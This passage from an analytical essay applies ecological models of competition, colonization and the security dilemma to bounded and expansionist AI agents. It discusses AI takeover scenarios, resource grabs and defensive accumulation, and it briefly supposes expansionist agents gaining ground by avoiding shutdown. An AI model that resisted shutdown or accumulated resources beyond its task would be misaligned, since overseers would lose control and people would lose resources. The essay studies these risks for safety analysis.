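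Zhang and Becks (2025), in *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness*, tested how often species meet Tilman's conditions. They grew 12 species of green algae separately, at 12 concentrations each of nitrate, ammonium and phosphorus, and estimated how each species grew on each nutrient and how fast it used that nutrient up. They then predicted what would happen in 960 mixtures of two to six species over 12 days.

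The predicted shares matched the observed ones with an average accuracy of 83.4%. A comparison model that shuffled the shares at random within each mixture scored 53.5%. The predictions were about as good for combinations of nutrients that Zhang and Becks had not used when they grew the species alone. They were less accurate for mixtures of six species than for mixtures of two. The mixtures did not run long enough to show every final exclusion, so the accuracy figure measures how well the model predicted their composition during the experiment.

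Their method also needs far fewer experiments than one based on competition between the types. They had to grow each of the 12 species alone, while testing every possible combination would have required 4,095 communities. This advantage could matter even more for agents, because a developer can study its agent alone without releasing it among expansionists.

Coexistence was uncommon among the 66 possible pairs of species, and it depended on whether one nutrient could replace the other. Algae can use either nitrate or ammonium for nitrogen, so these are substitutable resources. Nitrate and phosphorus are both essential, and the scarcer one limits how fast algae grow.

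| | Essential resources | Substitutable resources |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that different resources limit | 30.3% | 37.9% |
| Of those, pairs that each consume more of what limits them | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Pairs that meet both conditions | 12.1% | 22.7% |

Essential resources make coexistence harder because a species that takes up a nutrient quickly usually also grows quickly on it. Its growth is then limited by the nutrient it takes up slowly, which violates Tilman's requirement that each species consume more of what limits it. With substitutable resources, a species usually depends most on the one it consumes most.

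Power and chips are both essential to an agent, and agents that run on the same hardware use them in nearly the same proportions. Neither type could therefore limit its own growth much more than it limits the other's, so coexistence based on these two resources alone is unlikely without a cap. Income from different groups of customers is more promising, because an agent can pay the same bills with money from a town council or a trading firm. A bounded agent that earns most of its income from customers the expansionists rarely serve has a better chance of meeting both conditions.

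### Estimating R* for agents

The experiments on R* used microbes, and comparable measurements on agents would take some care. An assessor could reduce the income or computing time available to one type in steps, and at each step check whether new instances still replace those that stop. The level at which replacement just keeps up with losses is the estimate of R*. The assessor would then repeat the test on the other type, at the same prices and over a similar period. Each test should be long enough to include the release of a new model. If operators retire old instances mainly when a new model appears, a shorter test would make R* look too low.

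R* depends on how often instances stop and how readily anyone replaces them, as well as on the running cost of one instance. In the invented example, the expansionists reduced their R* from 2.5 to below 1.0 solely by avoiding shutdown, so comparing electricity bills per instance would have shown no change.

Subsidies also complicate the comparison. If an owner pays an agent's bills no matter how much it earns, the agent's R* for income is effectively zero. The assessor therefore needs to find out how high the price of power could rise before the owner stopped paying.

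## Checking whether expansionists will leave for unclaimed resources

An expansionist agent could grow for a long time without touching the resources a bounded agent depends on, as long as there are unclaimed resources and the expansionist goes to them. Ecologists have a model for this, in which one species is better at holding ground and another is better at reaching it first. The model became popular partly because the R* rule had failed in the field. *Coexistence via competition, dispersal, and storage*, a textbook chapter, describes how David Tilman and his colleagues found that prairie grasses in Minnesota competed strongly only for soil nitrogen. Under the R* rule, the best competitors for nitrogen, two bluestem grasses, should have excluded everything else. They did dominate, but the plots they dominated were also the most diverse. Weaker competitors reached abandoned fields sooner,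 which suggested that fast arrival kept them in the prairie.

### The patch model

The ecologist Alan Hastings published the two-species version in 1980. He imagined a landscape of many equal patches, each of them either empty or occupied by one species. A fixed fraction *v* of occupied patches falls vacant each year. The holder spreads at rate *h* and can settle an empty patch or take one from the colonizer at once. The colonizer spreads at rate *c* and can settle only empty patches. If H and C are the shares of patches that the two occupy, then

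growth of the holder's share = H × [h(1 − H) − v]

growth of the colonizer's share = C × [c(1 − H − C) − v − hH]

On its own, the holder stops growing when H = 1 − v/h, which leaves a fraction v/h of the patches empty. A few colonizers arriving at that point gain c × v/h. They lose v to ordinary vacancy and h × (1 − v/h), or h − v, to takeovers, so their losses add up to h. They can therefore grow when rare if c × v/h is greater than h, which means

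c > h² / v

In an example with invented numbers, bounded agents are the holder and spread at a rate of 0.2, expansionists are the colonizer and spread at a rate of 0.8, and the vacancy rate is 0.1. The expansionists persist because their rate is above the required 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4. Bounded agents hold half the patches, expansionists hold a quarter, and a quarter are empty at any time. The holder's equation does not include the colonizer's share, C, so the expansionists cannot reduce the bounded agents' share however fast they spread.

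The balance depends heavily on how often patches fall vacant.

| Vacancy rate | Bounded (holder) | Expansionist (colonizer) | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.15 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 75% | 25% |

At a vacancy rate of 0.01, the expansionists would need a rate above 4 to survive, so they die out in this landscape, though they might do well in a newer one. At a vacancy rate of 0.2, the bounded agents can no longer replace their losses.

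The expansionists disappear at low vacancy rates only because the holder keeps settling patches until hardly any are left, which a bounded type would not do. If the bounded agents stop at 30% of the patches and settle only enough new ones to replace their losses, the expansionists hold 68% at a vacancy rate of 0.01 and 52% at 0.1. A stable landscape would therefore protect the bounded agents without eliminating the expansionists.

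The bounded agents are no longer safe if the expansionists are better at both spreading and taking occupied patches. If the expansionists gain the holder's power to take occupied patches and keep their rate of 0.8, they fill 87.5% of the landscape. The bounded agents would need a rate above 0.64/0.1 = 6.4 to survive in what remains, but theirs is 0.2, so they die out. This may be the more realistic case for AI agents. An agent with more money can usually afford both faster expansion and better lawyers, whereas a plant that puts its energy into many light seeds has less for each seedling.

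*Competition and biodiversity in spatially structured habitats* (Tilman, 1994) extended the model to any number of species. Each species must then spread faster than all those that can displace it. In the textbook chapter's example, where the best competitor makes up 20% of the community, each species has to spread about 1.56 times as fast as the next better competitor, so the fifth-best competitor has to spread about six times as fast as the best.

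Tilman and others also found that destroying habitat first hurts the species best at holding patches, because it is the slowest to reach new ones. If a quarter of the patches in the invented example become permanently unusable, the bounded agents fall from 50% of the original landscape to 25%, while the expansionists rise from 25% to 31%. With half the patches gone, the bounded agents cannot persist, but their decline can be very slow. If 55% were unusable, a small bounded population would shrink by only about 1% a year, so an observer might count it as a survivor for decades.

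### How strict the trade-off must be

Hastings assumed that the holder wins every contest for a patch. Calcagno, Mouquet and colleagues relaxed that assumption in *Coexistence in a metacommunity* (2006). They found that a weaker trade-off makes coexistence less likely, and that coexistence becomes impossible below a certain colonization rate.

The invented example shows that the bounded type may be able to lose only a few contests. Suppose either type can now take an occupied patch, and the bounded type wins a fixed share of these contests, whether attacking or defending. With a vacancy rate of 0.1 and the original speeds, it must win about 89% of them to recover from small numbers. The share is this high because expansionists arrive four times as often, so a bounded agent may have to defend its patch repeatedly, and a single defeat is enough to lose it.

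Calcagno and colleagues also allowed for pre-emption, in which an occupant is hard to displace because it got there first. Pre-emption prevents species from coexisting if they are too different, since a very fast colonizer leaves a slow holder too few openings. But it can make coexistence more likely overall if species spread fairly easily and the better competitor does not always win. In *Commentary on Calcagno et al. (2006)*, Adler gives an example in which two randomly chosen species have an 11.5% chance of coexisting without pre-emption, and a 28.4% chance when pre-emption cuts takeovers to a tenth of their usual rate. He notes that choosing the species differently could reverse the result.

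In a later talk, *Coexistence of species via a trade-off between colonization and competitive abilities* (2007), Calcagno and colleagues described coexistence as quite robust to moderate changes in both assumptions. An earlier analysis by Adler and Mosquera (2000) gives less support for coexistence among many species. They studied a related model in which better competitors die sooner, and found that high diversity resulted from assuming that a small difference in mortality makes a large difference in competitive ability.

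The model also works only if the holder takes ground from others, but a well-behaved bounded agent might keep what it has and never evict anyone. Yu and Wilson (2001), in *The competition-colonization trade-off is dead*, studied a similar situation in trees, whose seedlings cannot displace an adult and have to wait for it to die. They found that the trade-off alone cannot produce coexistence in this case, but it can if patches are dense in some places and sparse in others.

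In the simplest version, where the first to arrive gets an empty patch and nobody can be evicted, the expansionists spread until only 12.5% of the patches are empty. The bounded agents then settle new patches at a rate of 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025 and lose them at 0.1, so they die out even though nobody takes their patches. Both types compete for the same resource, empty patches, and the expansionists have the lower R* for it.

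Secure ownership is therefore not enough if ownership lapses. The bounded agents in this example would persist if they lost less than 2.5% of their patches a year, which means keeping each patch for more than 40 years on average. A right to renew a lease, or to pass a site on to a successor, could keep losses that low. For bounded agents that operators replace every few years, such a right may matter more than protection against seizure.

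The evidence from real species is mixed. Cadotte, Mai and colleagues (2006), in *On Testing the Competition-Colonization Trade-Off in a Multispecies Assemblage*, call the data supporting the trade-off ambiguous and note that most studies look at plants and their seeds. Livingston (2012), in *Competition colonization dynamics in experimental bacterial metacommunities*, describes what was then the first direct experimental illustration. The experiment varied colonization rates and the strength of the trade-off in bacteria on 96-well plates. Earlier indirect tests had given contradictory results. Even where the trade-off exists, it may not be why species coexist.

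### Leaving for space

The most ambitious hope of this kind is that expansionist AIs will move into space and leave Earth to everyone else. Bardi argues for a version of this in an essay written with the AI model Claude. A solar panel in orbit receives about 1,360 watts per square metre around the clock, whereas the best sites on the ground average about 200. He estimates that the effective advantage of orbit is ten to fifteen times, so AIs with a limited supply of panels would put them there. They might also prefer minerals from the Moon, Mars or asteroids, because lifting material out of Earth's gravity takes a lot of energy.

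Bardi compares the resulting boundary to a treeline, the height on a mountain above which grass grows but trees do not. The comparison makes people look safer than they would be, because trees cannot grow above the treeline, while Bardi accepts that AIs could cover cloudy land with solar panels and get less power from it. People would be safe only while the AIs had better uses for their panels. Even in his hopeful future, a smaller human population is short of minerals, recycles the ruins of the present civilization and perhaps returns to farming.

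Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI can take both Earth and the resources elsewhere. They add that any expansion into space starts on Earth. An AI that wanted only a few solar systems might still make Earth uninhabitable, because using up its resources would be the most direct way to reach the other systems.

Their reply is correct if taking occupied ground yields more than it uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site on Earth is worth 100 units of resources to an expansionist and that taking it uses 30. The agent gains 70 by taking it, even if a site in orbit is worth 1,000. The better site gives the agent a reason to pass up the one on Earth only while it lacks the resources to take both. If it has 30 units and taking either site uses 30, it goes to orbit first. If its holdings in orbit then double every year and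 there are about 1,000 good sites there, it runs out of them in ten years and has reason to return to the site on Earth.

A wider frontier would extend the delay, but probably not forever. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space an agent can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and an expansionist population that keeps doubling eventually runs short of new ground, wherever it starts. Between year 1 and year 10, the reachable volume grows at most 1,000-fold, about as much as a population that doubles every year grows in ten years. By year 20, the volume has grown at most 8,000-fold, while the population could have grown a million-fold.

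The reply fails if taking the site on Earth requires more than 100 units. It could require more than that if all the expansionists had left and had to travel a great distance back. But an agent that sends a copy to orbit can keep running on Earth, and the copy on Earth has no return trip to make. So the distance protects Earth only if no expansionist copy remains there, which someone would have to enforce.

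Those on Earth are worse off when leaving is expensive. If launch and construction costs cut the net gain from an orbital site to 50, the expansionist would take the Earth site first, for a gain of 70. Cheap launches could therefore help bounded agents by giving expansionists somewhere better to go early on, though they would also help expansionists grow. The early years matter because an expansionist that is busy in orbit for ten years gives bounded agents time to secure leases, sign agreements or build defences on Earth.

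Expansion might also be self-defeating. Sebastian (2026), in *Against Grabby Expansion*, argues that the energy needed to hold a civilization together rises faster than its reach, so expansionists burn out before they can colonize much. In his simulation, groups that stay a steady size last 4.5 times as long as groups that expand. He acknowledges that this is not independent evidence, because he built the rising energy needs into the simulation. The paper is self-published, and he leaves open whether expansionists could avoid burning out by splitting into groups that share the energy burden. Even if he is right about distant expansion, an agent that burns out far from Earth may already have used up the resources nearby.

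### The race for new ground

If expansionists do leave, the fastest may not make the best use of what they find. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson analysed interstellar colonization as a selection process. Colonists may want all kinds of things, but those at the frontier will be descended from whoever got there first, so the frontier would select for behaviour that kept a lineage at the front. This let Hanson predict, with few assumptions about what colonists valued, where they would settle, how long they would stay, how many "seeds" they would launch and how fast those seeds would fly.

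The waste comes from racing. For example, two agents might be moving along a line of 100 unclaimed sites, each containing 100 units of resources. An agent can use 50 units from each site to travel on at an ordinary speed and keep the other 50, or it can use 99 and go 1% faster. The first to arrive gets the site. If only one agent races, it reaches every site first and takes them all. If both race, each agent takes 50 sites and keeps 1 unit per site, for a total of 50 units. If neither races, each still takes 50 sites but keeps 2,500 units. Both would prefer that neither race, and they could agree to this if each could verify that the other complied.

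One reason to think that an agent with good or modest goals need not fall behind is that it can race for resources too. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano brought the term "strategy-stealing assumption" into discussions of AI, borrowing it from the mathematics of games. The assumption is that an agent can copy whatever strategy is working for its rivals and decide later how to use the resources it gains. An agent that wants happy people and one that wants paperclips might gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they make with them. If so, neither has an inherent advantage, and each should roughly keep the share it starts with.

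The assumption fails when a rival values growth or consumption for its own sake. Burning 99 units to go slightly faster is a waste for an agent that wants to build something with them, but it achieves the goal of an agent that wants to consume as much as possible as fast as possible. A rival that copies this strategy keeps pace but has almost nothing left to use.

The table extends the invented race to two agents, a builder that wants to use what it takes and a burner that only wants to burn it.

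| What they do | Units the builder keeps | Units the burner burns |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 50 | 4,950 |
| Both hold back | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Only the burner races | 0 | 9,900 |
| They split the sites, and only the burner burns | 2,500 | 4,950 |

An agreement to hold back would suit two builders, but it fails between a builder and a burner. The builder would gain 2,450 units and the burner would lose the same amount, so the builder has nothing to offer that would make both better off. This is why people who expect most races to end in a bargain still worry about agents like the burner.

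Some bargains may survive, as in the last row. If the two agree on a border, the builder keeps 2,500 units and the burner still burns as much as it would in a race, so a few extra units might persuade the burner to agree. But once the builder has slowed down, the burner could double its total to 9,900 by crossing the border. The agreement would therefore need an enforcer strong enough to stop the burner, and an arms race over the border could use up what the builder had saved.

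A fair objection is that the burner is an extreme case, chosen because it is the hardest agent to bargain with, and that nobody has to build one. An expansionist that wanted as many sites as possible, and did not care how it used them, would accept 60 sites at the slower speed instead of 50 in a race. The builder would then keep 2,000 units from the other 40 sites, instead of the 50 units it would keep by racing. Many expansionists may have goals like this, which leave room for a deal.

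Agents could also drift towards burning without anyone intending it. An agent that starts to treat growth as a goal in itself may move slightly faster than one that stops to ask what the growth is for. If successors inherit this change, selection at the frontier favours it. Selection also acts on smaller differences. An agent that will not lie or steal has fewer strategies to copy, one that has to protect human bodies has to carry air and food, and one that cares what its successors value has to spend time checking them before release. These handicaps may be small, but in Hanson's kind of race even a 1% difference in speed can decide who gets the next site.

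Where bargaining with expansionist agents fails, the remaining option is to prevent such agents from being created or growing large. A limit on launches or self-copying would do this, but it would need an authority able to watch everyone who might break it. That authority could also suppress harmless newcomers or stop useful experiments, so bounded agents might reasonably fear it as much as they fear the expansionists.

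### What a bounded agent loses by staying out

A bounded agent with secure access to what it needs has little reason to win the race for new ground. When the burner wins in the table, the builder loses everything it hoped to gain, but a satisfied agent would lose nothing as long as the burner stayed on the other side of the border.

Even a bounded agent that stays out of the race must settle some new patches to replace those it loses. In the patch model, an agent type that settles nothing loses half its patches in about seven years at a vacancy rate of 0.1, and in about 69 years at 0.01. To keep 30 patches at the higher rate, it needs three new ones every year. Expansionists that move on quickly might leave enough vacant patches behind, but if they fill every vacancy, the bounded agent would have to compete with them just to maintain its size.

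A bounded agent could instead claim a reserve early and live on that. At a vacancy rate of 0.01, it would need about 82 patches now to have 30 left after a century without settling any more. The required reserve grows about 2.7 times with each additional century, so with a long enough horizon, an agent whose goals require only 30 patches begins to behave like an expansionist, at least while unclaimed ground is available. Repairing sites and renewing leases would provide the same security with fewer resources, if the agent can count on being allowed to do so.

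A bounded agent that leaves the frontier to expansionists also gives up the chance to change its mind. People have often wanted more as they became richer, and an agent's owners may later give it a larger task. If expansionists have claimed everything by then, it will have to pay whatever price they ask. A bounded agent could protect itself by buying a right to some future share of the frontier without settling it. That right would have little value against an agent like the burner, which might use up the resources before the bounded agent came to claim them.

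## Counting the cost of defence

A bounded agent that already has all it needs may keep gathering resources to protect what it has, which is called defensive accumulation. If nothing limits this, the agent's modest goals are a poor guide to how much it will end up holding. In a strong version of this argument, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an AI that wants to defend even one thing until the end of time will prefer to use the universe's resources for defences, in case aliens turn up millions of years from now. An expansionist neighbour is a more immediate reason to arm, and if a satisfied agent's defences have to match a rival that keeps growing, the agent has to keep growing too.

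### Two attackers

Whether a bounded agent's defence has to keep growing depends on what the attacker wants. In an example with invented numbers, a bounded agent holds 100 units of resources, and an expansionist holds 50 units, which grow by 20% a year. The defence advantage is the number of units of attack that one unit of defence can stop.

Suppose the expansionist ignores cost and will spend everything it has to take the holding. The bounded agent then needs enough defence to stop all of it:

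defence needed after *t* years = 50 × 1.2^*t* / defence advantage

With a defence advantage of 10, the bounded agent needs 5 units for defence at the start and its whole holding after about 16 years. An advantage of 1,000 only postpones that point to about year 42. Each tenfold increase in the advantage delays it by 12.6 years, the time the expansionist takes to grow tenfold.

The agent runs short of units for defence sooner if it also has to pursue its goals. If its goals take 60 units, it can spare 40, and at an advantage of 10, defence takes all 40 after about 11 years. From then on the agent has to grow. By year 30, it needs about 1,187 units of defence to protect the 60 it uses for its goals, and its holdings are growing at 19% a year, so from the outside it looks much like an expansionist.

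Suppose the expansionist wants resources and won't spend more than it gains. With a defence advantage of 10, it would have to spend 100 units to overcome 10 units of defence and take a holding worth only 100. The attack is unprofitable whether the expansionist has 200 units or 200 million. The bounded agent therefore needs only a guard equal to its holding divided by the defence advantage.

| Defence advantage | Years until the guard takes the whole holding, if the attacker ignores cost | Fixed guard needed, if the attacker counts cost |
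|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 units |
| 10 | 16 | 10 units |
| 100 | 29 | 1 unit |
| 1,000 | 42 | 0.1 units |

So the argument that a satisfied agent must keep pace with its rival holds only if the rival ignores the resources an attack would use.

### What makes an attacker ignore the cost

The burner from the race for new ground only wants to use up resources as fast as possible, so it loses nothing by spending them on an attack, and no fixed amount of defence will deter it. An expansionist that values a spent unit at nine tenths of a kept one loses only a tenth of a unit for each unit it spends, so the bounded agent needs 100 units of defence instead of 10. Wealth alone doesn't make an attacker harder to deter, because a very rich attacker may hardly notice losing 100 units, but it would hardly notice gaining 100 either.

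A fixed guard also works only if the attacker's losses stay the same however large a force it sends. In a well-known model of battles by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, this is true when attackers have to fight one at a time. When a whole force can fight at once, a larger one wins faster and loses less:

losses = *N* − √(*N*² − *L*²)

Here *N* is the attacking force and *L* is the largest force that the defence can stop. In the example, 10 units of defence can stop 100 units of attack. An attacker that sends just over 100 units loses nearly all of them, but one that sends 1,000 loses only about 5 and gains a holding worth 100. The bounded agent would need about 44 units of defence to make that larger attack unprofitable, and after about 25 years it would need its whole holding for defence.

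Barriers can keep attackers from concentrating their forces. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, notes that an army can cross a river or a mountain range only a few soldiers at a time, while the defender can meet them with every soldier it can bring to the far side. A narrow, closely monitored network connection might protect a data centre in a similar way.

Software also makes concentration easier because an attacker can reuse a flaw it has found. Suppose finding a flaw in a common program takes 5,000 units. A single bounded agent holding 100 units is not worth that effort, but 100 such agents running the program hold 10,000 units between them. Each could correctly work out that it was not worth attacking alone and still lose everything. Running different programs would protect them better than strengthening each agent's defences.

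An attacker may also want to remove a future threat. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could see humans as dangerous even if they clearly had no interest in competing with it, because they could build a rival superintelligence that would. Suppose the expansionist sees a 5% chance that the bounded agent will one day produce a rival that takes everything. Once the expansionist holds 10,000 units, removing that danger is worth 500 to it, and the bounded agent needs a guard of 60 units instead of 10. The required guard reaches 100 units after about 32 years. The bounded agent could reduce this need by letting the expansionist verify that it isn't building a rival.

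A bounded agent will seldom know for certain whether a rival takes into account the resources an attack would use. Suppose the agent has enough defence against a rival that does, and sees a 2% chance that its rival does not. More defence can then improve its chance of keeping its holding by at most two percentage points. It should not risk much for so small a gain, just as an agent that wants a red car should not risk much to be certain that its car is red.

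### How large the defender's advantage is

Much of the debate about whether defenders have the advantage concerns space. One participant in an online discussion put the chance that space conflict mostly favours defenders at about 80%. Targets in space are far away and hard to reach quickly, so whoever reaches a resource first could protect it with a small fraction of what it yields. On this estimate, leaving burners unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Others are surprised by this confidence. If defenders lack a large advantage, they face an arms race with an opponent that enjoys building weapons and has no reason to agree to a limit.

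Robert Wiblin, drawing on an analysis by Beren Millidge, argues that known physics strongly favours defenders in wars between galaxies, so mature civilizations would probably keep whatever galaxies they were the first to settle. One physical reason, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), is that an invasion ship has to slow down on arrival and can't count on finding equipment there to help, so it has to carry its braking fuel all the way. By the ordinary rocket equation, a ship that has to slow down by three times its exhaust speed needs 19 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives, and one that has to slow down by six times its exhaust speed needs about 400.

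This protects a defender from capture but not from destruction, because a projectile doesn't need to brake. An attacker that wants the defender's resources may have to use too many of its own on the journey, while one that wants to eliminate a future rival needs far fewer. The participant who gave the 80% estimate accepted that large, efficient structures in space might be easy targets because they can't dodge quickly, and also worried that chain reactions, such as making a star explode, could destroy far more resources than the attacker used.

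The essay *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* suggests that a defender may have to expand in order to defend at all. Friendly AIs may answer to companies, police forces or governments that have no mandate or desire to settle space. An attacker that did settle it could eventually collect far more energy than anyone on Earth. Defenders on Earth might have the advantage early on, since a cheap projectile could wreck a huge structure in orbit, but they would have to attack first to use it.

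These arguments have little bearing on agents that share a power grid or a network. Wiblin thinks war between galaxies is probably billions of years away, while two data centres may be only a few kilometres apart. People have also misjudged the balance between attack and defence on Earth. According to Jervis, most European leaders before 1914 expected attackers to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Britain and France then expected defence to dominate the next war too, while Germany looked for ways to overcome it. An agent that assumed a defensive advantage of 10 when the real one was 2 would have only a fifth of the guard it needed.

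### What is worth guarding

A bounded agent can put less effort into defence by leaving some things unguarded, as animals do. In *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964), the ornithologist Jerram Brown argued that birds defend what is economically defendable, meaning that the benefit of holding it outweighs the time and energy required, the opportunities missed and the risk of injury.

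Brandt's cormorant nests on cliffs and islands along the Pacific coast of North America and feeds at sea. It defends its nest and a few feet of bare ground around it, but it can't keep other cormorants out of the ocean, however fiercely they compete for fish. Sage grouse could defend their food, but there is enough for all of them during the breeding season, so guarding it would gain them nothing and might attract predators to the chicks. The males put their effort into fighting over mates on a communal display ground instead.

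An AI agent's customers, like the cormorant's fish, can go elsewhere, and a guard can't stop them. The agent can keep them only by serving them well or signing long contracts. Its electricity supply and the files it runs from stay in one place, so they are easier to guard, but guarding them may still not be worthwhile. As an invented example, suppose a spare server is worth 20 units, a guard for it would cost 5, and there is a 10% chance of losing it without one. The guard would prevent an expected loss of only 2 units, so the agent should leave the server unguarded.

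Later field studies that measured both the costs and the benefits of defence have supported Brown's idea, but they concern animals whose rivals also have to save energy. A bird that spent all its strength on attacks for their own sake would leave few offspring, so natural selection tends to remove burners. Selection may not remove them quickly enough among AI agents, so the evidence from birds applies only to attackers that weigh costs against benefits.

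### When a guard alarms the neighbours

Even two bounded agents can drive each other to accumulate. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough to do that could also cut off another country's trade, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

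How bad this gets depends partly on the defence advantage. Suppose two bounded agents have defences that they could also use to attack, and one adds 8 units. At an advantage of 2, the other needs only 4 more to be as safe as before, the first replies with 2, and the additions keep halving towards a total of 16 units between them. At an advantage of one half, each reply would be double the last, at 16, 32, 64 and so on, and neither agent could ever stop, even though neither wants anything the other has.

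The other consideration is whether a neighbour can tell defences from weapons. Jervis combines the two considerations into four situations, which the table applies to agents.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defences look like weapons | Agents can protect themselves only by threatening others | Neighbours are alarmed, but modest guards may be enough |
| Defences look different from weapons | Bounded agents can show that they are peaceful, but may still feel pressure to strike first | Each agent can guard itself without alarming the others |

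Jervis thought most of history was closest to the top-right cell. AI agents probably belong in the top row too, because the chips an agent uses to search its own network for intruders can also be used to find ways into someone else's. It is harder to say which column they belong in, and the answer could change with the next discovery about software flaws.

The worst case is the top left, where even a state that wants no more territory has to act like an aggressor. Jervis recounts that in 1799 the French government wanted only to keep its earlier conquests, but believed it had to attack to do so. Its motive made little difference to the countries it attacked. A frightened bounded agent could likewise take the land or power supply of people living beside it, even though it has no use for either.

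### Sharing the guard

Bounded agents might avoid this growth by defending one another. Suppose ten of them in the original example, each with 100 units, pool everything against an expansionist that ignores cost. At an advantage of 10, they can hold out for about 29 years instead of 16, which is a useful delay, but the expansionist still outgrows them.

Pooling defence may save less than it seems to against an attacker that weighs what it spends against what it gains. A shared guard of 10 units would make it unprofitable to attack any one of the ten agents. But an attacker that spent 100 units to break through could take all ten holdings, worth 1,000 units. The agents therefore need 100 units of defence in total, or 10 each, the same as they would need alone. Pooling saves resources only if the guard can recover before the attacker reaches its next victim.

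A guarantee from someone stronger could do more. If defence has an advantage of 10, a guarantor needs defences worth a tenth of the attacker's holdings to keep up with an attacker that ignores cost. A government could pay for these by taxing the expansionist as it grows, and the bounded agents would not have to grow. The government would need to start while it could still make the expansionist pay.

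Guarantees can also remove reasons to accumulate that are unrelated to direct attack. Jervis notes that states unsure of their wartime supplies often try to control the sources, and that a reliable promise of access would remove this motive. For an agent, a firm electricity contract might replace a private power station. Jervis also describes a 1970s proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He expected it to encourage them to stay, because nobody would have to leave early to avoid a loss. An agent insured against losing its site would have less reason to hoard spare ones.

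These arrangements have failed in several ways. Members of an alliance may leave the work to others, which helps explain why three coalitions against Napoleon dissolved before a later one defeated him. A guarantor may change its mind, get a new leader, or need weapons that frighten third parties. Between the world wars, France needed to be able to attack Germany to protect its allies in Eastern Europe, which would have made it a potential danger to Germany. Similarly, a guarantor strong enough to stop an expansionist AI could become expansionist itself.

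Other expansionists may sometimes protect bounded agents unintentionally. If several expansionists of similar size watch one another, one that spends heavily on an attack becomes vulnerable to the rest. Jervis observes that one dominant nation has usually led the great campaigns of conquest, while coalitions of rough equals have tended to defend the existing order. This protection would weaken if one expansionist became much stronger than the others.

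### Telling defence from expansion

Defensive and expansionist agents may behave identically while a threat is growing, so it is most informative to observe them when it stops. In the original example, the expansionist has about 310 units after ten years, and with a defensive advantage of 10, the bounded agent needs 31 units of defence if its rival ignores cost. If the rival then stops growing for good, a defensive agent that can verify this should stop at 31. An expansionist in its place would keep building, perhaps citing some other danger.

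What an agent acquires is also evidence of its intentions. Jervis considers fortifications the clearest example of defence, because they can't move into anyone else's territory, and regards weapons that depend on surprise as almost always offensive. He also notes that states become suspicious when a rival builds transport links with no commercial value. For AI agents, backups and stronger locks are reassuring, but secret access to a competitor's supplier is not. Extra computing power is hard to interpret because it can be used for defence or offence.

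An assessor can also compare an agent's defences with the threat it faces. In January 1939, Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Germany was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that no combination of powers could successfully attack Germany any more, and asked what further arms were for. The same question is worth asking of an agent whose defences are already too strong for any plausible attacker to overcome.

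Another test is to offer an agent a credible guarantee, insurance or inspection of its rivals in return for some of its holdings. A defensive agent should be willing to make the trade. Refusal is weaker evidence of expansionist aims than it looks, because the agent may doubt the promise. Acceptance isn't conclusive either, because aggressors also value protection. In 1936, for example, the German foreign minister expected new fortifications in the west to change the balance in Central Europe, because France would no longer be able to enter Germany.

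Defensive accumulation can turn into expansion when the defences themselves need guarding. Suppose an attacker strikes only when it would gain more resources than it uses, and that it can also capture the defences. At a defensive advantage of 10, protecting 100 units takes 10, protecting those 10 takes 1 more, and the total defence settles at about 11. At an advantage of 1.25, the total is 400, four times the original holding. At 1 or below, it grows without limit. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained of a similar process in the defence of India, where every few years the generals found a new area to guard and the "gateways" kept "getting further and further away from India".

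The agent may also gradually come to value growth for its own sake, as in the race for new ground, especially if its operators reward growth because growth once kept the agent safe. Brown suggested that some songbirds keep large territories even when food is plentiful, because birds without a territory can't breed and aggressive birds leave more offspring. If an agent keeps acquiring resources after its rivals have stopped and a credible guarantor has offered protection, an assessor should treat it as expansionist, whatever it was originally trying to protect.

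## Telling a smaller share from an absolute loss

A bounded agent that nobody attacks can still end up with a tiny share of the total if its neighbour keeps growing. Suppose a bounded agent and an expansionist each start with 50 units of wealth, and only the expansionist's wealth grows, by 20% a year. (The numbers in this and later examples are invented.) After 20 years, the expansionist has about 1,917 units. The bounded agent still has 50, but its share has fallen from 50% to 2.5%. This is a relative loss, meaning a smaller share of the total. An absolute loss would mean having less than before, or being able to use less.

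A relative loss may matter in itself, depending on what the loser wants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which people stay wealthy through investments or government payments while AI systems control more and more of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues would consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's life got worse, because people could no longer direct most resources towards their own ends. Unlike an agent that keeps one town's water records, humanity might miss the other 97.5%, since many people want to go on improving the world.

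A falling share can turn into an absolute loss in several ways. The expansionist may deplete a resource that both agents use, or bid up the price of something in fixed supply. Its heat or pollution may damage what the bounded agent has. It may also gain enough influence to remove the laws that protect the bounded agent.

### Running down a shared stock

Suppose both agents draw water from a lake that holds 1,000 units and refills by up to 100 units a year. The bounded agent takes 10 units a year. The expansionist also starts at 10, but takes 20% more each year. For the first 12 years, the refill covers everything they use. Then the lake starts to shrink, and it runs dry in year 20. The bounded agent gets its full 10 units every year until then, so anyone who recorded only its water use would see no sign of trouble until the lake was nearly empty.

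The loss is more gradual when a resource renews quickly, as in the earlier three-resource example, where the bounded type kept 61% of the instances it could have had alone.

The expansionist can harm the bounded agent without wishing it any harm. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* makes a comparison with chimpanzees. People take their habitat only because they want the land and wood, and both species of chimpanzee are endangered even though many people try to protect them.

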